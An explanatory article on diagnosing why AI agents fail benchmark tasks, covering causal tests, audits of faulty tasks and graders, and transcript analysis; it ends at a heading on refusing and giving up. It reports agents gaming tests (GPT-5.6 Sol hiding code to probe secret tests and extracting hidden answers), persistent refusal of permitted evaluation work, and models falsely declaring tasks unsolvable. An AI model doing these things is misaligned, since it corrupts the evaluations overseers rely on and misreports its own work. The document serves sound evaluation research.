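# Testing explanations for why an AI agent failed an evaluation task

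## What it means to explain an agent's failure

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools such as a command line or a web browser and reading what they return. Companies, government institutes and academic groups evaluate agents by giving them collections of tasks, called benchmarks, and counting how many they complete. People use these scores to help decide which models to release and how far to trust them, but the scores do not show why an agent failed a task. A model's failure on a hacking exercise is somewhat reassuring if the model lacks the skill, but not if it failed because someone forgot to install a program. Evaluators therefore try to explain failures. Their explanations are claims about cause and effect, so they can be wrong, and experiments can test them.

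*Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines the failures of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on InterCode, a benchmark of fairly easy "capture the flag" exercises. In each exercise, the agent must recover a string of text, the flag, from somewhere on a computer. The researchers used a program that searches transcripts and can restart an agent from a saved point. A transcript is the full record of a run, which is one attempt by one agent at one task. In task 70, the flag is in a filesystem, and GPT-4o failed all five of its runs. In the transcripts, the agent struggled to mount the filesystem (open it for reading), which looked like the cause of the failures. When the researchers had it use fls, a tool for listing the files in a disk image, the mounting trouble went away, but the success rate did not rise.

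The researchers then noticed that the agent had come across a suspicious-looking file and moved on. The flag was near that file in slack space, the unused part of the disk space allocated to a file. They hinted at this, and the next run succeeded. The task itself may also be partly responsible for the failure, because the benchmark's own solution is to search for the flag spelled backwards, which the researchers found unnatural. The hint's success does not establish why the agent failed. The researchers report only one run with the hint, and it gave away part of the solution, so the agent may have lacked the knowledge or only the persistence to look.

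### Where a cause can lie

An agent evaluation has several parts, and a failure can start in any of them. The model writes text and decides which tools to call. The scaffold is the program that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and action loop. The tools act on an environment, such as a machine with files and perhaps a network connection, or a simulated customer. A grader, which may be code, a person or another model, decides whether the run counts as a success. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, add the harness, the infrastructure that hosts these parts and keeps the records. They also warn that the boundaries between parts can be unclear, since some benchmarks ship their own scaffolds and some model companies build tool calling into their interfaces.

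Seven kinds of cause come up repeatedly, and InterCode alone supplies examples of most of them.

An agent may fail because the task or the grader is defective. In task 59, the agent has to look up who owns an internet address. The owner has changed since the task was written, so the grader now marks the correct answer wrong. In task 15, the agent found the right flag but failed because the answer key mishandles a backslash.

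An agent may fail because it lacks a tool. Task 7 requires the agent to download and run a program on a machine with no internet access. Once Meng and colleagues turned on the network, the agent solved the task reliably.

An agent may fail because its scaffold is weak or its token budget is too small. In task 79, the agent had worked out how to break a triple layer of encryption, but it kept writing code that relied on variables from earlier steps, which the scaffold did not preserve. It solved the task after the researchers edited its code three times. The prompt had warned it about the variables, however, so one could equally attribute the failure to the model. Kirgis and colleagues also cite a study of cyberattack tasks in which performance kept rising with the logarithm of the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), up to 50 million tokens. A run that stops well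 short of that may fail only because its budget was too small.

An agent may fail a task because it refuses or gives up. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 6,390 transcripts of nine anonymised models attempting hacking exercises. In about 30% of its runs, one model did almost nothing but refuse, for hundreds of messages at a time. Another model wrote letters of resignation.

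An agent may fail because the task arrives in the wrong form. Evaluators call it a modality gap when the model could solve a problem as text but fails it as an image. InterCode's task 55 hides some characters in a picture, and the scaffold had no way to show pictures to the model. The agent solved the task when it was given the characters as text.

Missing knowledge is harder to identify, as the slack space in task 70 suggests. In task 47, the agent copied the octal (base-eight) numbers 063 and 070 as if they were decimal. Encouraging it to consider other encodings was enough for it to get them right, so it had the knowledge but had not used it.

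The last category is the capability limit, a failure that remains under every reasonable set-up because the model lacks the needed skill or knowledge. Task 86 requires a classical method of breaking the Vigenère cipher, and GPT-4o never applied it correctly, even after the researchers hinted at it several times. That is decent evidence of a capability limit in GPT-4o, though trying a few hints is far from testing every reasonable set-up.

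### METR's three types of failure

Much of the vocabulary for sorting these causes comes from guidelines that METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, published in March 2024. METR wanted a test score to reflect what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work to draw out its abilities, which is called elicitation. Someone who steals a model and retrains it, or who merely prompts it cleverly, may get more out of it than the evaluator did. Doing all possible elicitation before every test is expensive, so METR proposed doing the basic elicitation first, looking at the failures that remain, and treating each according to how easily someone could fix it.

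METR calls a failure "spurious" if it is unrelated to the model's underlying ability, a bug fix or a modest amount of training data or scaffold work would remove it, and the same fix would work for nearly any set of tasks. Bugs always count, and other examples are refusing on ethical grounds and submitting an unchecked answer with plenty of budget left. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether more elicitation would help. For example, the model may reason wrongly about a tricky technical concept or struggle to use information from earlier in the run. METR's middle category is tradeoffs, where an easy fix exists for the task at hand but may hurt performance on others. In one of its examples, an agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of budget. Telling it to hurry would fix that run but harm others.

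For bad habits of the model, METR offered three further marks of a spurious failure:

- An attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct it.
- GPT-4, then a leading model, could learn to recognise it with high accuracy.
- It recurs, and mostly in the same direction.

The third mark separates a bias from poor judgement. An agent that always underestimates how hard tasks are may need only a reminder, while one that misjudges its budget in both directions has a real failure. A similar distinction applies to missing knowledge. The failure is spurious if a general note in every prompt would supply the missing fact, such as today's date or how the tools work, but real if the fact matters only to one task. By that rule, GPT-4o's ignorance or neglect of slack space counts as a real failure, even though one sentence fixed it.

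The label determines how a failure is scored. If a failure is spurious, the evaluator may fix the problem and rerun the task, patch the run and let it continue, or count the run as a success. Real failures stand, provided the evaluator has first made an honest attempt to remove such failures on a separate set of practice tasks. For tradeoffs, the evaluator may choose either treatment. Labeling errors therefore affect the result. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that wrongly treating failures as spurious can overstate a model's capabilities, and that other misclassifications can understate them. METR's "real" category explicitly includes failures that a better scaffold would fix if someone did the work of building it, so a real failure is not necessarily a capability limit.

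When METR proposed the scheme, it had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method, or confirmed by experiment that the failure types are natural groups or behave as expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". UK AISI nevertheless adopted the term "spurious failure" for a problem that slightly more elicitation would remove. In its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR was still dividing failed runs into seemingly genuine and seemingly spurious ones, and that classification can itself be tested.

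### A failure explanation as a contrast

To call a failure spurious is already to make a prediction: fix the named thing and the agent will do better. A failure explanation, stated exactly, is the claim that a named factor caused the failure, so that changing this factor alone would make success more likely. Its strength is a difference between two rates:

effect = success rate with the factor changed − success rate of the same set-up left alone

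Suppose an agent fails a task, and the transcript shows that it called an image decoder that wasn't installed. The evaluator runs the task 20 more times unchanged, and the agent succeeds in 4 runs (20%). With the decoder installed, it succeeds in 13 of 20 runs (65%). The estimated effect is 45 percentage points, with a 95% interval of very roughly 18 to 72. The decoder matters, but 40 runs are too few to estimate its effect precisely. Something else must also cause failures, because 7 runs failed with the decoder installed.

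If the evaluator had installed the decoder and run the task only once, a success would not have shown that the decoder helped, because this agent succeeds one time in five without it. If the evaluator had made a useless change, run the task five times and accepted any success as confirmation, the probability of a false confirmation would have been 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The evaluator therefore needs to run both the unchanged and the changed set-up repeatedly and compare their success rates.

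*CausalFlow* (2026), by Bonagiri and colleagues, uses a weaker definition. It gives a step of a failed run a responsibility score of 1 if at least one of several proposed replacements flips the result to success. The method re-executes the later steps deterministically where it can, which keeps luck out of that part of the test. It is legitimate to claim that some correction at that step would have saved the run, but a single flip is poor evidence for this when the agent makes new decisions after the change.

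Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, build the subtraction into their score. They restore a failed run to the point just before a chosen step, replace the agent's action there, and let the same agent continue five times. Then they do the same with the agent's original action put back, a control they call a paired placebo, and subtract:

score = average of Y(new action) − average of Y(original action)

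Here Y is 1 for a continuation that succeeds and 0 for one that fails. The placebo accounts for the agent's own chance of recovering, any effect of the restart, and random variation, which is considerable. Canale and Soulis began with 78 failures by small models on simulated back-office work, each on a task that the agent had failed in at least two of three attempts. In 16 of the 78, the agent succeeded in two or more of five restarts with nothing changed. Successes were even less stable. Of 65 successful runs, 24 succeeded again in fewer than four of five restarts. This left 103 of the 143 candidate runs with outcomes stable enough to use.

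The formal model in Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) shows why this instability occurs. At each step, the agent sees everything so far and samples an action at random, and the environment returns a result. The finished run gets a score between 0 and 1. Changing one step forces the agent to resample every later step, so any difference in the outcome combines the effect of the change with new random variation. Repeating the continuation gives a distribution of outcomes rather than a single one. Shah's permitted changes include a null change, which resamples the same step from the same model as a baseline.

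### Several true explanations

Under this definition, a failure can have more than one cause. CORE-Bench is a benchmark from Princeton in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the benchmark's standard scaffold and 78% with Claude Code, a scaffold from Anthropic, which also makes the model. The team then corrected the grading of eight tasks and dropped a ninth that had become impossible, and the score rose to 95%. Both the scaffold and the grading had lowered the original score. Changing the scaffold added 36 points, and fixing the grading added another 17. These figures depend on the order of the fixes, because many of the grading errors surfaced only once an agent was good enough to give correct answers that the grader rejected.

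An effect also depends on the model, the task and the set-up. The earlier Opus 4.1 did almost 10 points worse with Claude Code than with the standard scaffold. On a different set of tasks, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) concludes that the companies' own scaffolds made no huge difference for Opus 4.5 or for OpenAI's GPT-5. Even when an effect is large, its cause can be unclear, because a scaffold combines prompts, tools and an action loop. The Princeton team changed all of these at once and was unsure which had mattered. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to Claude Code, or instructions that helped weaker models may have started to hinder a stronger one.

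Causes can also interact. If an agent lacks both a working tool and a fact that the task requires, supplying only one of them will not fix the failure. In task 70, the mounting fix may have been useless by itself but still necessary for the hint to work.

### Seeing a factor and changing it

Most explanations of failure begin with someone reading a transcript and noticing something wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that labelling a finished transcript is not enough to distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. They cite MAST, a well-known catalogue of 14 ways teams of agents fail. One category is poor checking of results, but according to MAST itself, such lapses "appear frequently even in successful runs". A reader who saw only failed runs would find these lapses repeatedly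 and blame them for the failures.

Comparing failures with successes helps, but it is not enough to show what caused a failure. Hard tasks tend to produce long runs, and long runs contain more blunders of every kind, so almost any blunder will be more common among failures whether or not it did harm. A behaviour can also be a result of the agent's difficulties rather than their cause. In the UK AISI transcripts, long messages of resignation went along with fewer tool calls. The models may have failed because they gave up, or given up because they were already stuck, and AISI says that its data do not show whether fixing the refusals and tool problems would have led to more solved tasks. Kirgis and colleagues, who strongly advocate reading transcripts, advise evaluators to count how often a behaviour occurs in successes and in failures, to adjust for differences between tasks and models, and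 even then to make no causal claim without an experiment or something close to one.

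## Audits of the task, the grader and the test environment

A failed run is poor evidence about an agent if the task was impossible or the grader would have rejected a correct answer. Evaluators therefore try to rule out these faults before looking for weaknesses in the agent.

The simplest check is to run a reference solution, an answer that the task's author knows to be right. If the grader rejects it, something is broken. If the grader accepts it, the task can be passed, but other correct answers may still fail. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, the grader runs tests that came with a human programmer's original fix. In one problem, the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the original fix created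 but the problem description does not mention. The original fix passes, but a fix that works equally well without a function of that name fails with an import error.

Reference solutions also go out of date. The CORE-Bench team ran every task by hand three times when they built the benchmark, but they later dropped one as impossible. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, that task needed a dataset from a web address that no longer works.

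Evaluators also check the results for signs of a broken task. A task that nearly every agent fails may be broken or just hard. A task on which stronger agents do worse than weaker ones is more suspicious, because difficulty should hurt the weaker agents more. For example, if the answer key breaks one of the task's own rules, an agent that follows the rule will fail, while one that overlooks it may pass.

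### The τ-Bench Airline audit

Kirgis and colleagues used both patterns to audit τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark from the company Sierra. In each of its 50 tasks, the agent handles customer service for an airline, and another model plays the customer. The agent must follow a written policy while it looks up and changes bookings in a database. The grader compares the result with an answer key.

The researchers had results from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all with the same simple scaffold. They first searched for tasks with a success rate below 5% across all agents, and for tasks that the more capable agents failed relatively often. They used these to write and refine a rubric for two model judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judges received the prompt, the transcript, the agent's submission and the answer key, but not the grader's verdict, and decided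 whether the run should have passed. The researchers then checked each task themselves. They found faults in 25 of the 50:

- In nine tasks, the answer key contradicted the airline's policy, for instance by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids.
- Eight tasks had ambiguous instructions. In one, the customer wants to cancel a reservation but the instructions do not specify which.
- Eight tasks had database or grading errors. In one, the tool for upgrading a passenger's cabin changed only the price.

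Other auditors judged some of these tasks differently. A team at Amazon had audited the same 50 tasks in 2025, which Kirgis and colleagues discovered only after finishing their own analysis. The Amazon team flagged 24 tasks as faulty, and Kirgis and colleagues flagged 25. The two teams agreed on 41 tasks, calling 20 faulty and 21 sound, whereas random flagging at the same rates would have produced agreement on about 25. Most of the faults are therefore probably real, but the teams disagreed on nearly one task in five. The model judges flagged almost all of the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered faulty, but GPT-5 also flagged 12 of the tasks they considered sound, and Sonnet 4.5 flagged nine of those.

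Kirgis and colleagues then recalculated a score called pass^5, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of five attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. If the agent succeeded in cᵢ of nᵢ runs on task i, and there are T tasks, the estimate is

pass^5 = (1/T) × Σ C(cᵢ, 5) / C(nᵢ, 5)

where C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five runs from n. When the researchers excluded the 25 faulty tasks, the average across the 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They concluded that the original benchmark had hidden about half of the agents' capability.

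### Dropping faulty tasks and repairing them

The evidence that the tasks were faulty comes from reading them, and the doubling of the average score adds almost nothing to it. An average of 20.8% over 50 tasks equals 10.4 solved tasks, and 40.0% over 25 tasks equals 10. The 25 excluded tasks therefore contributed only 0.4, an average score of about 1.6%. Dropping any 25 tasks with scores that low would have nearly doubled the average, whether the tasks were broken or merely too hard for the agents. The screening also directed the researchers towards tasks with low success rates.

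An agent that failed a faulty task might have failed it even if the task had been sound. If the researchers had repaired the 25 faulty tasks and rerun the agents, the average over all 50 tasks could have been anywhere from about 20%, if the agents still failed every repaired task, to 70%, if they always succeeded. Treating 40% as the agents' true score on the whole benchmark assumes that they would do exactly as well on the repaired tasks as on the others.

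Using pass^5 also makes ambiguous tasks look nearly impossible. If a customer has two reservations and does not say which one to cancel, an agent that guesses will match the answer key in half of its runs, but in all five runs only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵).

Repairing a task is a better test than dropping it, because the agent can attempt the task with the suspected cause changed. While translating τ-Bench into Japanese, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026, *J-tau*) found six airline tasks that were unsolvable or had no single correct answer. They fixed these tasks, for example by adding missing information to the customer's instructions. They then ran each task three times in the original English version and three times in the Japanese one, with the same scoring rules.

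| Model | Six repaired tasks: original → repaired, in Japanese | 41 other airline tasks: English → Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.8% → 77.8% | 95.1% → 85.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 33.3% → 77.8% | 94.3% → 91.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 33.3% → 11.1% | 68.3% → 55.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 16.7% → 0% | 30.1% → 27.6% |

The two strong models improved greatly after the repairs, even though they did slightly worse in Japanese on the tasks that needed no repair. The faults had therefore caused some of their failures. The two weak models did no better after the repairs, so the same fault can explain one agent's failures but not another's. Each figure for the repaired tasks rests on only 18 runs, and the change of language may have hidden a small benefit for the weak models, but the contrast between strong and weak models is large.

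Fixing a real fault in a task may change the score little, even for a strong model. Yano and colleagues also repaired 12 tasks in which the agent works for a shop. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 2.8 points on these, almost exactly as much as on the shop tasks that needed no repair.

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re used automated checks and a model judge to audit Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. They found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. After they fixed these, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the ranking of the agents hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.958). In this benchmark, the defects affected estimates of what an agent can do much more than they affected comparisons between agents.

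### Faults that success rates miss

A search for tasks with very low success rates will miss many faults. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) instead began with the policy documents in τ²-bench, a later version of τ-Bench, and examined each clause for gaps, undefined terms and conflicts with other clauses before looking at any runs. Cao then checked whether failed runs depended on those clauses, and whether a competent human employee could have defended the agent's choice.

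This audit found seven airline tasks affected by ambiguous policy. In two of them, the policy allows compensation "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" a booking. The agents usually took this to mean that a customer who changed nothing should get no compensation, but the answer key awards it. Three models attempted each task four times. The screening threshold that Kirgis and colleagues used, a success rate below 5%, would have picked out only one of the seven tasks. On another, the models succeeded in nine of their 12 runs.

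Cao's results also show that the other warning sign, stronger models doing worse, can rest on very little data. GPT-5 scored highest of the three models on the unaffected tasks, at 64.5%, but lowest on the seven affected ones, at 32.1%. Cao argues that this would be strange if the seven tasks were merely difficult. The reversal is a sensible reason to inspect those tasks, but it depends on a handful of runs. GPT-5 succeeded in nine of its 28 runs on them, against 12 and 10 for the other two models. The wording of the policy is much stronger evidence of a fault.

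Sierra has since adopted many fixes proposed by users. By Cao's count, the next version, τ³-bench, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven. These fixes changed the customers' instructions or the answer keys, but not the policy. Two tasks depend on the same unclear policy clause, but the correct answer is now to allow a workaround in one and refuse it in the other. New tasks written under that policy could have the same problem.

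### Problems that models keep failing

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified after the best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. It wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. It selected 138 problems, 27.6% of the total, that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked every problem an engineer flagged.

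OpenAI found serious faults in about 82 (59.4%) of the 138 problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow because they required details of one particular solution, like the function name get_annotation. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they checked for behaviour that the problem description did not specify. One such problem came from a code change that had fixed three separate bugs, but its description covered only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had assorted faults. All of these problems had passed an earlier review in 2024, in which three experts examined each candidate for the benchmark.

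The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 had trouble solving, not to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are about 16% of the 500, and the best model was failing about 19%. If that model had failed every faulty problem, those problems would have accounted for all but about 3 percentage points of its failure rate.

However, models sometimes pass faulty problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter called edit_only, which the description does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the real project had added a parameter of that name around that version. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had seen material about the fix in training. One model's success therefore does not prove that a task is fair, and an evaluator who inspects only the tasks that every model fails will miss faulty tasks that some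 models pass from memory.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set of 731 public coding tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Agents that could run the code then investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task, forming a view before they saw the automated analysis, and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the whole benchmark is broken. The best models passed 80.3% of it, so at least a tenth of the tasks must be both broken and passable.

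### Regrading answers by hand

Even when the task is sound, the grader may be wrong, and the direct test is for a person to read the rejected answers. The CORE-Bench team raised Opus 4.5's score with Claude Code from 78% to 95% this way. The grader accepted numerical answers within a range calculated from the team's three manual runs, so where those runs had given identical results, it rejected correct answers over tiny rounding differences. Other tasks were vague enough that the grader marked a valid interpretation wrong. The team read Opus 4.5's answers on the affected tasks and accepted all of them.

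Few of these errors were visible when the team built CORE-Bench, because the best agents then scored only about 20%. By the time of the regrading, Opus 4.5 often solved tasks by methods slightly different from those the team had planned for. Evaluators therefore cannot audit a grader once and rely on the result for every later model.

METR has had similar trouble with HCAST, its collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Kirgis and colleagues, citing a 2025 post by METR, report that a scoring bug led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. METR (2026) later revised the larger suite that draws on HCAST, removing 15 of its 170 tasks and updating 53, generally because the tasks had confusing descriptions, had scoring errors or were easy for agents to exploit. The new results do not show how much these corrections mattered, because METR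 added 73 tasks at the same time. Its estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one early version of GPT-4.

Regrading only the failures biases the score, because it can raise the score but not lower it. Graders also accept bad answers. In SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers judged that 9.4% of all tasks had tests so incomplete that a partial fix could pass. Kirgis and colleagues also cite a METR study in which software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the SWE-bench solutions that passed the tests. An evaluator who wants an unbiased score also has to check a sample of successes.

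### Separating crashes from failures

Some runs end because a server or a tool stops working, and these runs should not count against the agent. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR usually starts six runs per task and often has to restart some because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. It then checks whether the model had enough tokens.

It can be difficult to decide which errors to attribute to the infrastructure. τ-Bench's software treated empty replies and malformed tool calls as infrastructure errors. It retried such runs up to three times and, if the error persisted, left them out of the score. Yano and colleagues point out that the model itself had produced these errors. When they counted these runs as failures, the airline score of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, fell from 93.3% to 28.7%. Half of its 150 airline runs had ended with an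 empty reply. The strongest models rarely made such errors, and their scores changed little.

A run can also fail because the test machine is too slow or has too little memory. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team first ran the tasks with far more time, processing power and memory than they should need, and then chose limits that did not affect the scores. Version 4.0 produces fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and replies that exceed the model's output limit, which more memory would not fix.

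Evaluators can test the infrastructure as a whole by running the same tasks on two systems. METR did this with five models when it moved from its own software, Vivaria, to UK AISI's Inspect. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher on Vivaria, and the other three models showed no significant difference. METR suspects GPT-4o and o3 were sensitive to differences in the scaffold, including its prompts. Only three tasks showed a significant difference between the systems, so faults in Inspect are unlikely to explain many of the failures METR records there.

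### Runs that exploit the test

An agent may also pass the grader without doing the task. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, warns that this may become more common as models improve, and encourages evaluators to search transcripts for it. Evaluators must then decide how to score any such runs they find, and that decision can greatly change the result.

METR (2026) ran into this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

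METR summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon, the time a human expert needs for tasks that METR predicts the agent will complete 50% of the time. METR's standard rule counts cheating runs as failures, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours). Counting the same runs as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because it left no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

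The standard rule scores a run as a failure if the model cheated, so a recorded failure may mean only that the model took a shortcut on a task it could have solved honestly. Scoring the run as a success instead assumes that the model would have solved the task without cheating. An evaluator could test this by closing the loophole and running the task again. Changing the instructions might also help, because METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

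## Reading transcripts of failed runs

Once evaluators have ruled out a broken task or grader, they usually look for the cause of a failure in the transcript. This requires no new runs, and the transcript often contains an obvious possible cause, such as an error message or a refusal. But an evaluation can produce thousands of long transcripts, so evaluators read some by hand and have a language model search the rest.

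### From a question to a set of labels

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) sets out a procedure for reading transcripts. The researchers come from UK AISI, its US counterpart CAISI, METR, Princeton and several other institutions. The paper's running example is Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking exercises on which models had scored unexpectedly low.

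The evaluator starts with a broad question, such as whether the low scores can be trusted, and collects the transcripts in a database with the model, task and score for each run. The guide suggests removing incomplete runs at this stage, but that is risky if the model caused the run to stop, as with the empty replies in τ-Bench.

A random sample of transcripts shows roughly how common a problem is, but a targeted one finds problems faster. Dubois and colleagues suggest sampling both passes and failures, and looking at runs that ended near a limit, suspiciously short successes, and models that solved a hard task but failed an easier one. They also recommend tasks on which repeated attempts had mixed results. These are especially useful for explaining failures, because the reader can compare a failed run with a successful one by the same agent.

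Reading transcripts narrows the question "Why did the agent fail?" to something a program can search for. For example, to help check whether a missing tool caused the failure, a program can search for "command not found". In the Cybench runs, the researchers noticed agents declining steps as too dangerous or stopping halfway, so they searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search missed refusals that used other words.

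They therefore wrote a rubric, a set of rules for labelling a transcript, and gave it to a model judge. The rubric had four categories: no refusal, a partial refusal followed by real progress, an indirect refusal in which the agent avoids the task without saying so, and a persistent refusal. In early trials the judge sometimes carried on with the hacking exercise instead of grading it, so they clarified the context in the prompt. The guide also advises evaluators to make the judge explain its decision before giving a label and cite the relevant passage, because judges sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript.

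Evaluators do much of this work with two tools, Inspect Scout and Docent. Inspect Scout, which the UK AI Security Institute built with the company Meridian Labs, runs such checks on thousands of transcripts in parallel. The institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes ready-made checks for refusals, calls to unavailable tools and signs that a model knows it is being tested. Docent, made by the research lab Transluce, was used in the InterCode experiments. It has a feature that helps evaluators turn a vague idea such as "cheating" into a decision procedure that a judge can apply.

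People then label a sample of the transcripts, ideally without seeing the judge's answers. Comparing their labels with the judge's gives the judge's precision (the share of flagged runs that really show the behaviour) and recall (the share of runs with the behaviour that the judge flagged). The sample has to include runs that the judge did not flag, or people won't find the cases it missed.

The researchers validated the refusal rubric on 400 transcripts labelled by one person. The judge detected refusals with an F1 score (an average of precision and recall) of 0.998 and chose the correct category out of four 99% of the time. While reviewing these results, the researchers noticed that some models abandoned the task and claimed it was unsolvable. They added this behaviour to the definition of an indirect refusal and ran the judge again on the same transcripts. Because they had used these transcripts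 to revise the rubric, the second run was not an independent test. Kirgis and colleagues recommend checking the final rubric on transcripts that weren't used to write it.

The new definition also makes the label less useful as an explanation, because it counts both refusing on principle and declaring a task unsolvable as refusals. A model that refuses on principle may comply if someone changes the prompt, but one that declares a task unsolvable may be unable to solve it.

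### Comparing failures with successes

A label says only that something happened in a run. To measure how closely it goes along with failure, Kirgis and colleagues recommend calculating a risk ratio:

risk ratio = success rate of runs with the label ÷ success rate of runs without it

A ratio of 1 means that runs with the label succeed just as often as runs without it. Suppose an agent makes 200 runs, of which 80 succeed and 120 fail. In most runs, its first program crashes with a page of error messages. In some runs, it also submits its answer without testing it.

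| Invented example | Success rate with the label | Success rate without it | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program crashes | 72 of 180 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 1.0 |
| Answer submitted untested | 13 of 70 (19%) | 67 of 130 (52%) | 0.36 |

The crash occurs in 90% of the successful runs, where the agent reads the error message, fixes the program and continues the task. Someone who read ten failed runs and no successful ones would find the crash in about nine of them and would probably blame it for the failures.

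Submitting an untested answer looks much more harmful, but task difficulty could explain the difference. Suppose half of the runs were on easy tasks, where the agent succeeds 70% of the time, and half were on hard tasks, where it succeeds 10% of the time. On easy tasks, 7 of 10 untested answers and 63 of 90 tested answers were right. On hard tasks, 6 of 60 untested answers and 4 of 40 tested answers were right. Testing made no difference on either kind of task, and untested answers did worse overall because the agent skipped testing more often on hard tasks.

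Task difficulty can also hide the harm an error does if the error happens mostly on easy tasks. Evaluators can reduce both problems by comparing runs on the same task. Transluce's guide *Docent Agent* suggests doing this when one model scores lower than another, then checking whether the failure modes account for the gap.

Real data contain errors much like the invented crash. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs. They then used Docent, with GPT-5 as the judge, to label 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks: AssistantBench (web research), SciCode (programming scientific algorithms) and CORE-Bench. The table gives the share of failed runs with each label, then the share of successful runs with the same label.

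| Label | AssistantBench | SciCode | CORE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure in using a tool | 32.1% / 24.5% | 97.7% / 100% | 89.7% / 83.9% |
| Barrier in the environment | 56.4% / 2.3% | 43.8% / 28.0% | 40.3% / 10.6% |
| Broken instruction in the answer | 67.0% / 44.7% | 10.5% / 0% | 62.8% / 28.1% |

Tool errors were nearly as common in successful runs as in failed ones, and on SciCode they were slightly more common in successful runs. So few runs solved a whole SciCode task that "success" on SciCode here means passing at least one part of it. Taken literally, the SciCode figures mean that every successful run had a tool error. The errors are unlikely to have helped. More plausibly, agents that do more work make more calls, and the judge flagged a run for even one failed call. Agents also often recover from errors. SciCode runs in which the agent fixed a failed test or tool call succeeded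 48% of the time, compared with 31% for the others.

The leaderboard's figures show that tool errors were present in many failed runs, but they give little reason to think that the errors caused the failures. Even so, in the talk *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs*, Kirgis (2025) listed tool-calling errors first among the main reasons agents fail. Kirgis and colleagues later wrote that in many evaluations such errors "account for upwards of 50% of failed tasks", citing the leaderboard and one other study.

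The link between failure and barriers in the environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, comes partly from how barriers were labeled. On AssistantBench, barriers were about 24 times as common in failures as in successes, but the rubric flagged a barrier only if the agent never gave a final answer. A run without an answer can hardly succeed, so most of the contrast comes from this definition. On CORE-Bench, the judge had to decide whether a barrier was "impassable", which also depends partly on whether the agent got past it. Kapoor and colleagues checked some of the judge's labels by hand and found precision of 87% to 100%, but they did not check the labels for tool errors or barriers, and they did not measure recall.

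Some of the researchers' most convincing findings needed no statistics, because anyone can confirm them by reading the instructions and the code. AssistantBench tells agents to return an empty answer if they cannot find the information, but the scaffold told them to write an answer and mark the task as unsuccessful. Some models therefore explained why they were abstaining, and the grader marked the explanation wrong. In τ-Bench, the researchers found through the transcripts that one scaffold's prompt contained actual test examples, so they dropped all of that scaffold's results from their comparison.

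### Refusing and giving up

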